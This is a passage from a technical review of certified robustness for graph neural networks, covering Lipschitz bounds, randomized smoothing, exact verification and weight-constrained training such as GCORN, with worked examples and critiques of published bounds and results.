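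For feature changes, a GCN allows a shortcut that makes the cost independent of the graph. Ignore the graph, and let LipSDP find ρ and the multipliers for the small ordinary network with the same weights. Then use the same multipliers at every node. In a two-layer GCN without a final activation, the input change that reaches node v's weights is row v of SΔX. Applying the small network's inequality to each row and adding over the nodes gives

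‖change in hidden outputs · W₂‖_F² ≤ ρ · ‖SΔX‖_F².

Since S has norm 1, the right-hand side is at most ρ · ‖ΔX‖_F², and the second multiplication by S cannot increase the left-hand side. The small network's bound √ρ therefore holds for the GCN on every graph. A similar argument works for deeper networks because the eigenvalues of S lie between −1 and 1. For a GIN, the bound is √ρ · ‖S‖₂^L.

Used this way, LipSDP tightens the weights' contribution to the bound but does not change the graph's factor. In the 2 × 2 example, it lowers the bound from 6 to the true value of 0.6.

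### Other routes to a certificate

Several methods certify predictions without a Lipschitz constant:

| Route | Changes covered | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex relaxation | flips of binary features, limited per node and in total | a proof or no answer | an optimisation problem for each prediction |
| Sparse randomized smoothing | added and deleted edges or binary features | a proof about a majority vote, at a chosen confidence level | many runs on random copies |
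| Exact verification | features within given ranges, and flips from a chosen set of edges | a proof or a counterexample | a search that can grow exponentially |
| Moment propagation | feature changes of limited Euclidean length | a probabilistic certificate | carrying means and variances through the network |

Zügner and Günnemann introduced convex relaxation for GCNs in 2019. The method finds a range for the input of each ReLU under all permitted feature flips. If the range lies entirely above or below zero, the unit is linear there and causes no error. Otherwise the method replaces the ReLU with a larger, convex set of possible outputs. For inputs between −1 and 2, this set is the triangle between the ReLU curve and the line joining its endpoints. At an input of 0, it allows outputs up to 0.67, although the real output is 0.

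The smallest margin in this relaxed network is a lower bound on the smallest margin in the real network, and is much easier to compute. The prediction is safe if this bound is positive, but a negative bound is inconclusive because the attack may exist only in the relaxation. Since the ranges depend on the input, the method can take into account which units are inactive, while a global Lipschitz constant must treat those units as active.

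Later work extended relaxation to edges. In *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features* (2024), Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff allow both features and edges to be uncertain, and push a set containing every possible value through the network. Their algorithm's running time is polynomial in the number of uncertain edges and input features. The set may contain values that no real attack produces, so this method can also end without an answer.

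### Certifying a vote

Randomized smoothing replaces the network's single prediction with a majority vote of its predictions on randomly altered copies of the input. As with NoisyGNN's noise, an attack that barely changes the distribution of these copies cannot overturn a large majority. The method works for any network because the proof relies on the random changes, not the weights.

Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann adapted the method to sparse graphs in 2020. If every pair of nodes in Cora had a 1% chance of being flipped, each copy would gain about 36,600 false edges, seven times the number of real ones. Their scheme uses separate probabilities for additions and deletions, so it can delete many edges while adding very few. The certificate then gives the number of additions and deletions the vote can withstand.

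Ennadir and colleagues used randomized smoothing, not their Lipschitz bounds, to obtain the certified-accuracy curves for NoisyGCN, the GCN version of NoisyGNN. Abbahaddou and colleagues did the same for GCORN. A higher curve shows that a network's votes stay correct and consistent under the random changes. A small Lipschitz constant may contribute to that, but the calculation doesn't use its value. The curves also certify the majority vote, while the papers' theorems concern the network's own output. A curve based on the Lipschitz bounds would use each node's certified radius instead.

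*Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (2023) uses the structure of graph networks to improve such certificates. It deletes edges at random and blanks the features of random nodes. An altered feature can affect the target only if its message reaches it. Suppose an attacker controls one neighbour, whose only path to the target is a single edge. If the method deletes edges with probability 0.6 and blanks nodes with probability 0.25, the message arrives with probability 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. The winning class is therefore safe if its lead in probability exceeds twice that, or 0.6.

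This guarantee holds however much the attacker changes the neighbour's features, which no Lipschitz bound can ensure for a network with unbounded outputs. However, the method relies on noise, and no certificate is possible once the probability of the message arriving reaches 0.5, so the network must classify well with much of its input missing.

### Exact verification

Certifying a node's label against a single deleted edge requires no theory, because one can run the network once with each nearby edge removed and check whether the label changes. But the number of cases grows quickly with the number of deletions allowed. Choosing five edges out of 100 gives about 75 million combinations.

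*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) uses a constraint solver to rule out many combinations of edge flips at once. Its tool, GNNev, writes the network as a list of constraints, with a yes-or-no variable for each edge the attacker may flip. It adds a constraint that some rival class scores at least as high as the predicted one. Any solution to these constraints is a successful attack, and if there is no solution, no permitted attack works.

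GNNev starts with the last layer and adds earlier layers only if needed. It represents the layers not yet added by ranges for their outputs, so a contradiction found before all layers are added proves robustness. These ranges widen with depth, much as the product bound grows. On Cora, with sum aggregation and one permitted flip, their average width rises from 0.58 in the first layer to 92 in the third.

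Liu and colleagues tested three-layer ReLU networks of the GraphSAGE type, which use one weight matrix for a node's own vector and another for its neighbours' aggregate. A GIN with one weight matrix per layer is a special case of the version with sums. The GCN does not fit the pattern, because its edge weights depend on the degrees at both ends. The table gives results for networks with sums and a limit of 300 seconds per prediction:

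| Dataset | Deletions allowed | Solved | Proved robust | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1 | 2,708 of 2,708 | 2,544 | 5.1 s |
| Cora | 10 | 2,708 of 2,708 | 2,251 | 8.1 s |
| MUTAG | 1 | 188 of 188 | 6 | 3.4 s |
| MUTAG | 5 | 148 of 188 | 4 | 57.6 s |
| ENZYMES | 1 | 600 of 600 | 582 | 36.3 s |
| ENZYMES | 5 | 152 of 600 | 43 | 85.2 s |

The figures for Cora and ENZYMES overstate robustness because the tests compare the predicted class with only one other class, while Cora has seven classes and ENZYMES has six. The tests do this to match an earlier verifier by Hojny and colleagues, from *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (2024). MUTAG has only two classes, so its check is complete. Deleting one edge can change the prediction for 182 of its 188 molecules, though some of these deletions leave a graph that is not a valid molecule.

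The paper's ablation tests give a lower count for Cora. With two deletions allowed, 1,943 nodes (72%) are robust with sums and 1,200 (44%) with means. Liu and colleagues conclude that networks with means are the most vulnerable of those they tested. These counts are better evidence on the choice between averaging and summing than the accuracies under Mettack, because the solver searches for the worst attack on each network separately. But the tests used GraphSAGE networks, so they don't settle the comparison between the GCN and the GIN.

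GNNev also handles changes to node features. In a network that aggregates by mean, allowing the length of a username to vary between 1 and 10 changed the prediction for 29.1% of the nodes tested on a dataset of Amazon reviewers. Added edges are harder to handle, because almost every pair of nodes is a candidate. For the node-classification datasets, Liu and colleagues allowed only one randomly chosen new edge into each node, so the guarantee covers only those edges.

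### Propagating distributions

In *Robustness and Generalization in Uncertainty-Aware Message Passing Neural Networks*, Chernikova, Laber and colleagues (2026) use a distribution to represent each feature's uncertainty from noise or limited measurement precision. They carry the distribution's moments, such as the mean and variance, through the network. They then use the resulting distribution of a node's vector to derive probabilistic certificates against feature changes of limited Euclidean length. Unlike smoothing, the calculation needs no random sampling.

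Linear steps transform means and covariances exactly, but activations do not, so Chernikova and colleagues approximate them with polynomial expansions. A guarantee therefore also needs a bound on the approximation error. For example, if the input of a tanh has mean 3 and variance 1, a first-order expansion multiplies the variance by the squared slope at 3 and gives about 0.0001. The true output variance is about 0.007, because the input sometimes falls into the steep part of the curve.

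Memory can also become a problem on large graphs. Neighbours share inputs, so their vectors are correlated, and capturing all the correlations takes a full covariance matrix. For Cora with 16 hidden features, that matrix has about 1.9 billion entries.

### When a Lipschitz bound is the better choice

The Lipschitz bound is faster than GNNev or smoothing. Once the weight norms are known, one run of the network gives the margins and radii of all nodes. GNNev takes 5.1 seconds per node, or almost four hours for Cora on a single processor core. Smoothing needs many runs, and even if 1,000 runs all choose the same class, they show only that its probability is at least 99.3%, at 99.9% confidence.

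The bound also suits continuous features, such as sensor readings, that an attacker can shift slightly at many nodes. A certified radius covers every combination of shifts within it, and the proof works for tanh as well as ReLU. Exact verification is usually better for a few edge flips, since the Lipschitz bound often cannot certify even one.

The third use is training. The product of the norms changes smoothly with the weights almost everywhere, so training can reduce it at every step. An exact verifier returns a yes or no, which provides no gradient for training. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, judge LipSDP too computationally demanding to use in training. Juvina and co-authors instead restrict the weights so that a tight bound takes little computation.

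Even the norm of a single matrix can be underestimated. The usual method, power iteration, repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the matrix and its transpose, and its estimate approaches the spectral norm from below. If it stops early, the estimate is too small and the certified radius too large. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (1, −1) has norm 2.828, but the starting vector (1, 0) gives an estimate of 2.24, which would inflate the radius by 26%.

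Delattre and colleagues approach the norm from above by repeatedly replacing the matrix G with GᵀG, then taking the matching root of the Frobenius norm. For the same matrix, the successive values are 3.162, 2.872 and 2.830. Every value is a valid upper bound, so the certificate still holds if the iteration stops early, though it is less tight.

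## Training networks to have small constants

Training can limit the weight norms in the product bound, but it cannot change the graph's factor. If every weight matrix in a GCN has a spectral norm of at most 1, a network of any depth does not increase the Frobenius distance between two feature matrices. For the same guarantee in a GIN, the weights must also offset the graph's factor. On the four-leaf star, where S has norm 3, this requires a weight norm of at most 1/3 per layer.

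The certified radius depends on the ratio of the margin to C, so shrinking the weights of a trained network does not increase the radius if the margins shrink in proportion to C. The methods below therefore limit C during training, so that the network can learn large margins within that limit.

### Four ways to limit a weight matrix

The singular values of W are the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions, and the spectral norm is the largest of them. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0.5, −0.5) has singular values of 1.41 and 0.71. Four methods change them as follows:

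| Method | New singular values | Norm at most 1? | Main work per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing by the spectral norm | 1 and 0.5 | yes | a few products of W with a vector |
| Clipping at 1 | 1 and 0.71 | yes | a full singular value decomposition |
| Parseval regularisation, one step with β = 0.1 | 1.27 and 0.74 | not always | one update with products of W and its transpose |
| Björck iteration, run to convergence | 1 and 1 | yes | several products of matrices |

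The first method, spectral normalisation, shrinks every direction by the same factor, even those that were already weak. It usually relies on power iteration, which can underestimate the norm, so a certificate should use a norm recomputed after training.

Clipping lowers only the singular values above a threshold. *A General Recipe for Contractive Graph Neural Networks* (Bechler-Speicher and Eliasof, 2024) shows that a threshold of 1/‖S‖₂ makes a layer nonexpansive. For a GIN with one weight matrix per layer, the threshold on a star graph with 100 leaves is 1/11. The paper also covers layers with one matrix, W₁, for a node's own vector and another, W₂, for the sum of its neighbours' vectors. Such a layer is nonexpansive if ‖W₁‖₂ ≤ a and ‖W₂‖₂ ≤ (1 − a)/‖A‖₂ for some a between 0 and 1. The paper contains no experiments.

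Parseval regularisation, from Cisse and colleagues, penalises the size of WᵀW − I, which is zero when the columns of W are orthonormal. One gradient step on the penalty replaces W with (1+β)W − βWWᵀW, which turns each singular value s into s(1 + β − βs²). This lowers values slightly above 1 and raises values below 1. If β is small, the next step on the classification loss can undo this correction and leave the norm of W above 1.

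### GCORN and the Björck iteration

GCORN, the robust GCN of Abbahaddou and colleagues, replaces each weight matrix with a nearly orthonormal one in every forward pass. It first divides W by its spectral norm. It then repeats the update

W ← W(I + ½Q), where Q = I − WᵀW.

For the matrix above, the first iteration runs as follows:

1. Dividing by √2 gives rows (0.707, 0.707) and (0.354, −0.354), with singular values 1 and 0.5.
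2. WᵀW has rows (0.625, 0.375) and (0.375, 0.625), so Q has rows (0.375, −0.375) and (−0.375, 0.375).
3. I + ½Q has rows (1.1875, −0.1875) and (−0.1875, 1.1875).
4. Multiplying W by this matrix gives rows (0.707, 0.707) and (0.486, −0.486).

The singular values are now 1 and 0.69. Three more iterations raise the smaller one to 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999, and the second row approaches (0.707, −0.707).

To turn a singular value s into 1, the update would have to multiply it by 1/s. With q = 1 − s², this factor is

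1/√(1 − q) = 1 + q/2 + 3q²/8 + …

The first-order update keeps the first two terms. Higher orders keep more terms, so they need fewer iterations but more matrix products per iteration. The first-order update equals a Parseval step with β = ½. Unlike Parseval training, GCORN repeats the step and passes the training gradient through it, so the classification loss is computed with the corrected weights.

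The iteration converges if ‖WᵀW − I‖₂ < 1, which requires every singular value of W to lie strictly between 0 and √2. Dividing W by its spectral norm first meets the upper limit, because no singular value can then exceed 1. Without this step, a singular value of 2.83 would grow in magnitude to 7.07 after one iteration and 166 after two. A singular value of 0 stays at 0, which is unavoidable when W has more columns than rows. For example, GCORN's network for OGBN-Arxiv turns 128 features into 512, so at most 128 singular values can reach 1, but the spectral norm is still at most 1.

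When every singular value s starts at or below 1, stopping the iteration early cannot push any of them above 1, because every term of the series is nonnegative and the shortened series therefore never exceeds 1/s. Small singular values may still be well below 1 at that point, however. A singular value of 0.01 takes 13 first-order iterations to pass 0.95.

Abbahaddou and colleagues report that the computation is proportional to e³ for e hidden features, whatever the size of the graph. With first-order updates, training took 4.8 seconds on Cora, compared with 2.8 for a GCN, and 78.4 seconds on OGBN-Arxiv, compared with 77.8. The overhead was larger on CS, a co-authorship network with 6,805 features per node, where training time rose from 6.1 to 15.5 seconds.

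Orthonormal weights also remove one source of looseness in the product bound, though the looseness from the activations remains. If W₁ and W₂ both have orthonormal columns, so does W₁W₂, and the norm of the product equals the product of the norms. The GCORN paper motivates the method with its Theorem 4.1, which uses row and column sums, but orthonormality does not make these sums small. A column with 1,433 entries and Euclidean norm 1 can have absolute values that sum to almost 38. The spectral bound derived earlier for feature changes is a better justification for GCORN.

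### Accuracy under feature attacks

Abbahaddou and colleagues tested networks with two graph layers and an MLP readout, averaging over ten runs. They used 16 hidden features, except on OGBN-Arxiv. One attack adds Gaussian noise to the features, scaled by a factor ψ. Another, PGD, follows the gradient of the loss, with a perturbation rate of 15%. The table gives accuracies in per cent:

| Dataset | GCN, noise ψ = 1 | Parseval, noise | GCORN, noise | GCN, PGD | Parseval, PGD | GCORN, PGD |
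|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 41.7 | 55.3 | 57.6 | 54.1 | 68.6 | 71.1 |
| CiteSeer | 38.2 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 52.3 | 62.1 | 65.6 |
| PubMed | 60.1 | 61.3 | 65.8 | 66.1 | 68.9 | 72.3 |
| CS | 69.9 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 71.3 | 77.3 | 79.6 |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 66.4 | 66.1 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.6 | 68.1 |

On Cora, GCORN gains 15.9 points over the GCN under noise and 17 under PGD. Parseval regularisation gains 13.6 and 14.5 points, so most of the improvement comes from controlling the weights at all, rather than from the choice of method. On OGBN-Arxiv, GCORN gains less than a point in both tests, which is within the spread between runs.

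Nettack, a third attack, targets 40 nodes that the network classifies correctly. GCORN comes first on three datasets. It trails RGCN on PubMed (70.8% to 71.7%), and on OGBN-Arxiv it trails AirGNN, a defence with adaptive residual connections (55.8% to 56.7%). Each of the 40 nodes accounts for 2.5 percentage points in a single run, so neither 0.9-point gap is meaningful.

The same method also helps the GIN, although it does not change the graph's factor. On Cora, accuracy rises from 54.5% to 66.7% under noise with ψ = 1 and from 61.4% to 69.5% under PGD. The gain is smallest on PubMed, at 1.5 to 2.5 points.

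### Where GCORN loses

Abbahaddou and colleagues also let three attacks change 10% of the edges on four datasets. GCORN has the highest accuracy in eight of the twelve tests. It loses the other four:

| Attack and dataset | GCN | GCORN | Best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mettack, PubMed | 60.7 | 71.8 | 84.8 (GNNGuard) |
| PGD, PubMed | 75.3 | 77.4 | 84.3 (GNNGuard) |
| DICE, PubMed | 79.4 | 78.1 | 79.8 (RGCN) |
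| DICE, Cora | 74.9 | 78.9 | 79.7 (Parseval) |

GCORN does worse than the undefended GCN on PubMed under DICE. Small weight norms limit a false edge's effect on the output but do not help the network detect that the edge is false. GNNGuard's 13-point lead under Mettack probably comes from its pruning.

Some of these attacks seem weak. GCORN's accuracy on Cora under the PGD edge attack is 79.9%, slightly above the 78.8% that the paper reports for first-order GCORN without any attack. The undefended GCN scores 76.7% on Cora in a combined test of Mettack and feature noise at ψ = 5, but only 41.7% in the main test at ψ = 1. The two experiments must scale the noise differently, so their results are not comparable.

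### The cost in accuracy and expressive power

These shallow networks lose little accuracy on unaltered data. On Cora, the GCN scores 79.2%, while GCORN scores 78.8% with first-order updates and 80.8% with third-order updates. In graph classification, GCORN gains 0.7 points on PROTEINS and 0.6 on D&D but loses 0.9 on NCI1. All these differences are within the spread between runs. Under PGD attacks, GCORN is more accurate on all three graph datasets, by 6.8 to 8.7 points.

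A strict limit on every layer can still make training harder, because small scores keep the cross-entropy loss high. Suppose a document has 20 words and preprocessing divides its features by 20, so its feature vector has length 0.22. On a ring of such documents, a GCN with weight norms of 1 and no biases produces score vectors no longer than 0.22. With seven classes, the softmax can then give the correct class a probability of at most 0.175, only slightly above the 0.143 of a random guess. Multiplying the scores by a fixed number solves this problem without changing any certified radius. An unconstrained readout can also make the scores larger, but C must then include the readout's norms.

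Requiring a weight matrix to be orthonormal is also stricter than bounding its norm. A square orthonormal matrix cannot suppress any direction, even one that carries only noise, while a clipped matrix can, because clipping leaves small singular values unchanged. The choice of activation matters more under either constraint, as the example of |x| and GroupSort showed.

Small weight norms can also make deep networks lose the differences between nodes. Oono and Suzuki's over-smoothing theorem implies that each layer of a ReLU GCN with weight norms of 1 at least halves these differences on the four-leaf star, so at most 0.1% remains after ten layers. GCORN's experiments do not test this because they use only two graph layers.

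### Limiting the product instead of each layer

Requiring every layer to have norm at most 1 excludes many networks whose overall constant is small. In the earlier 2 × 2 example, the layers had norms of 3 and 2 but the network's constant was only 0.6. *Training Graph Neural Networks Subject to a Tight Lipschitz Constraint* (Juvina, Neacșu and colleagues, 2024) allows many of these networks by instead constraining a tight Lipschitz constant for the whole network, derived from the graph's spectrum.

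Non-negative weights illustrate how such a constant can be both tight and cheap to compute. In a GCN, the slopes of 1-Lipschitz activations can only reduce the entries of the matrix that maps input changes to output changes, because S and the weights have no negative entries to cancel. For matrices without negative entries, smaller entries mean a smaller spectral norm. The constant is therefore at most

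‖W₁W₂ … W_L‖₂ · ‖S‖₂^L,

and a ReLU network reaches this value when all its units are active. The 2 × 2 example has no negative weights, so the formula gives exactly 0.6.

The formula can fail when some weights are negative. The small ReLU network for |x| from the LipSDP example has weight vectors (1, −1) and (1, 1), whose product is 0, but its Lipschitz constant is 1.

Non-negative weights also restrict what the network can compute. With an increasing activation, raising a feature can never lower any class's score, though it may raise some scores more than others. With ReLU, no biases and non-negative features such as word counts, the input to every ReLU is non-negative, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and the network is linear.

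The formula uses only the small weight matrices. If a GCN's first layer on Cora were written as an ordinary layer, its weight matrix would have about 168 billion entries, while W₁ has 22,928. The ratio is the square of the number of nodes, and Juvina and colleagues report the same reduction for their method.

Their algorithm updates one weight matrix at a time and then projects it back onto the permitted set. This suits a limit on a product because the permitted set is convex when the other matrices are held constant, which makes the projection tractable. They tested the method on node classification with feature attacks and report that it is effective on various datasets.

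### Limiting the response of a graph filter

In networks that learn a graph filter a₀I + a₁S + a₂S² + …, the coefficients can also amplify a change. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Probabilistic Lipschitz Constraints* limits the filter's response, a₀ + a₁λ + a₂λ² + …, to at most c in absolute value at every eigenvalue λ of S. After each gradient step, the algorithm moves the coefficients back towards the set that satisfies this limit.

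The projection in the paper does not quite enforce the limit. It changes coordinates so that each coefficient has its own limit, but this change does not preserve the largest response. On the four-leaf star, S has eigenvalues 1, 0.5 and −0.3. With a limit of c = 1, the coefficients a₀ = 1.01 and a₁ = −0.80 pass the paper's test, but the response at −0.3 is 1.25. For a filter with K coefficients, the response exceeds the limit by at most a factor of √K, so using c/√K as the limit fixes the method.

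A second gap appears when a layer has several features, because the method limits each filter separately. If a layer with 16 input and 16 output features uses the filter I for every input-output pair, each filter has constant 1, but the layer multiplies some input changes by 16.

If the graph changes over time, the method samples eigenvalues from their expected range and applies the limit at each. For a filter with five coefficients, the paper's formula requires 2,617 samples for 99% confidence that the limit holds on 95% of the range. A simulation of flocking agents used 1,000 samples, and the constrained network performed nearly as well under attack as one trained against that specific attack. In a second test, finding the source of a signal, the constrained network matched one trained against the attack and lost very little performance on clean data.

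### Starting weights and training time

*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues, 2025) studies whether robustness depends on a network's initial weights. The paper assumes gradient descent with step size η on a smooth loss, whose gradient changes at most q times as fast as the weights. Let W₀ be a layer's initial weights, W_t its weights after t epochs and W* the local optimum that training approaches.

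The gradient is zero at W*, so one step increases the distance to W* by a factor of at most 1 + ηq. The assumption η ≤ 1/q makes this factor at most 2. After t epochs,

‖W_t‖ ≤ 2^t · ‖W₀‖ + 2^(t+1) · ‖W*‖.

Substituting this into the feature bound for a GCN gives a robustness bound that grows with the initial norms and the number of epochs. Like Theorem 4.3, the corresponding GIN theorem is flawed because it contains a term that does not shrink as the attack gets smaller.

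The bound is too large to be useful numerically, since 2³⁰⁰ is about 10⁹⁰. The paper suggests replacing 2^t with (1 + ηq)^t, which it describes as roughly linear in t for small η, but this approximation also requires tηq to be small. With ηq = 0.01 and 300 epochs, the linear version gives 4, while the true factor is about 20. The more basic problem is that the growth with t comes from the proof technique. If training converges to W*, the norm of W_t approaches that of W*, however many epochs follow. One can also measure the norms of a trained network directly.

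Ennadir and colleagues prove that the influence of the initial weights fades with time if the loss is strongly convex. The losses of networks with hidden layers are generally not strongly convex, because a strongly convex loss has only one minimum, and swapping two different hidden units changes the weights without changing the function the network computes.

The measurements are more informative than the bound. The experiments used two-layer GCNs trained on Cora and CiteSeer, with PGD and Mettack attacks on 10% to 40% of the edges. During training, accuracy on clean data rose and then levelled off, while accuracy under attack peaked and then declined. Stopping training near that peak therefore makes the network more robust and lowers clean accuracy only slightly.

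Larger initial weights also made the networks more vulnerable. With Gaussian weights, changing the variance altered the attacks' success rate by 5 to 15 percentage points at the larger attack budgets. Networks with uniform or orthogonal initial weights also became more vulnerable as the scale of those weights increased. In an ordinary network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the best and worst of several common initialisation schemes gave similar accuracy on clean data but differed by about 60 percentage points under attack.

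These results support choosing a small initial scale, which takes no extra effort. They do not show that the weight norm is the cause, because the initial scale also affects which solution training finds and how large its margins are.

### Robustness on unseen nodes and graphs

Adversarial training minimises the loss on copies of the training data that have been altered to raise the loss as much as possible. A network can resist attacks on its training data but not on new data, which is called robust overfitting. Two recent lines of theory concern whether small weight norms reduce this overfitting.

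The first uses uniform stability, the approach that Verma and Zhang applied to single-layer networks without attacks. In work presented in 2025, Cao, Li and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, extend it to adversarially trained GCNs with L layers. For n training nodes and T training steps of size η, their bound on the expected gap between training nodes and new nodes is proportional to

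(η · L · G)^T · (αε + L · G/n),

where α measures how strongly a feature change affects the gradient. The factor G combines limits on the features, the activation, the graph and the weights. For two layers, it contains up to the third power of the weight limit, measured by the largest row sum. Lowering that limit from 2 to 1 can therefore divide G by 8 and the first factor by 8^T. Cao and colleagues accordingly recommend penalising weight norms, especially in deep networks.

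The formula supports this advice qualitatively but does not provide a usable guarantee. If ηLG is 1.1, the first factor exceeds 10¹² after 300 steps. If ηLG is below 1, the formula shrinks towards zero as training continues, which contradicts the remark in the paper that more steps may widen the gap. The term αε also doesn't shrink as n grows, so even unlimited training data would not close the gap under this bound.

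Cao and colleagues also recommend the GCN's normalised matrix over A + I. On the four-leaf star, their formulas for the largest row sum give 9 for both matrices. The actual values are 1.46 for the normalised matrix and 5 for A + I, which support the recommendation much better.

The second approach, PAC-Bayes, examines how much random noise the trained weights can tolerate before the scores change noticeably. A network that tolerates more noise needs less precise weights, and the theory limits how far such a network can overfit. Liang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks*, start from an earlier bound for GCNs that classify whole graphs. It compares the error on new graphs under attack with the share of the m training graphs whose margin under attack is at most θ. Up to a constant and a small additional term,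 the difference is at most

√( (B + ε)² · L² · h · log(Lh) · P² · R / (θ² · m) ).

Here B bounds the length of each node's feature vector, h is the hidden width, and P is the product of the weight norms. R is the sum of ‖W‖_F²/‖W‖₂² over the layers, and this ratio roughly counts the directions each matrix uses.

The weight norms and the margin appear as P/θ, the same kind of ratio that determines the certified radius. Small norms therefore help on unseen graphs only if the margins remain large. Keeping R small conflicts with GCORN, whose orthonormal weights make R as large as possible because their singular values are all equal.

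A GCN with one graph layer of 16 hidden features, a readout for two classes and orthonormal weights has L = 2, P = 1 and R = 18. With B = 1, ε = 0.1, θ = 0.5 and the 188 graphs of MUTAG, the expression is about 10, which makes the bound vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

Liang and colleagues tighten this bound by using more noise in directions that hardly affect the output. With k classes, the output for each graph responds to at most k independent directions, so they can replace the leading factor of the hidden width with k. In the example, this divides the quantity under the square root by 8 and lowers the bound to about 3.6, which is still above 1. Their analysis also assumes that the limits on the weight norms are at least 1, so it cannot show any benefit from smaller limits.

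Both theories cover edge attacks, but the earlier PAC-Bayes bound doesn't limit the number of changed edges. The GCN's S has norm 1 on every graph, so the gap between the error on training graphs and on new graphs stays bounded even if the attacker changes every edge, but the training error under such an attack may be very high. For now, the accuracies that Abbahaddou and colleagues measured on attacked test nodes are better evidence of robustness on unseen data than either bound, though only for the attacks they tried.
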